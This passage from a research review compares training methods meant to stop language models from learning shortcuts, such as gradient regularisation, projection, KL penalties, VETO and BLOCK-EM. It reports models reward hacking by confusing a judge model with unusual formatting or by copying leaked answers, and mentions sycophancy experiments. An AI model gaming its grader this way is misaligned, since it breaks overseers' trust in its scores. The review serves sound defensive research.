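Gradient regularisation can be used without knowing what the shortcut is. It subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the expected reward, which favours solutions where small weight changes have little effect on that reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that reward hacking often depends on narrow peaks in the proxy reward, such as those produced by unusual formatting that confuses a judge, and that the penalty steers training away from them.

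In one test, a small language model judged solutions to school mathematics problems, and the model being trained could get a high score by confusing this judge. The table shows the trained models' true accuracy.

| Training | Model with 0.5 billion parameters | Model with 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No constraint | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
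| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The extra computation is modest. In another mathematics experiment, it lengthened each parameter update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

Gradient regularisation may fail if a shortcut works reliably over a wide range of weights, because such a shortcut does not form a narrow peak. Copying a leaked answer could be an example, since the method did not prevent it in the TDGA experiment.

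### Where projection has an advantage

Projection does not require trainers to choose how strong to make a penalty. Suppose a weight w strengthens a shortcut and contributes −w to the training loss. With a penalty of λw²/2, the total is lowest at w = 1/λ, so if λ is 10, training leaves the shortcut with a strength of 0.1. Projecting out this direction keeps w at exactly zero if it starts there. A very large λ would keep w close to zero, but it could also prevent useful learning, as the KL penalty did on the algebra task.

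Projection still requires other choices, such as how many directions to block and when to recompute them. Its lack of an adjustable penalty also makes it harder to trade some protection for better learning. In the sycophancy experiment from the comparison of seven methods, projection produced a single result, while adjustable methods produced a range of trade-offs. Removing only part of the blocked component would have given projection a similar range.

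An exact constraint is most useful when trainers know which signal to block, as in the video experiment, where VETO outperformed two loss-based methods. It offers less protection when they have only a few examples of good behaviour.

### Comparisons that are still missing

No published study appears to compare the more carefully designed forms of projection with CAFT, BLOCK-EM and gradient routing on the same problem. Azarbal and colleagues tested only the simple form, so we can infer little from their results about how VETO or GRASP would rank. It is also unsafe to compare percentages across papers, because the models, tasks and judges differ.

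Most of these experiments were also designed to limit the effects of bad training data or a faulty reward. None tested whether safety training could teach a model to refuse because of a request's purpose instead of its wording. Researchers could test this directly by training copies of the same model, each with a different method, on harmful requests that all contain alarming words, and then varying the purpose and wording of the test requests separately.

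Each method should have the same reference examples and a similar budget for tuning. Mixing those examples into ordinary training would be an essential baseline. Researchers should also repeat each run several times and train for several epochs, since BLOCK-EM's protection weakened with longer training.
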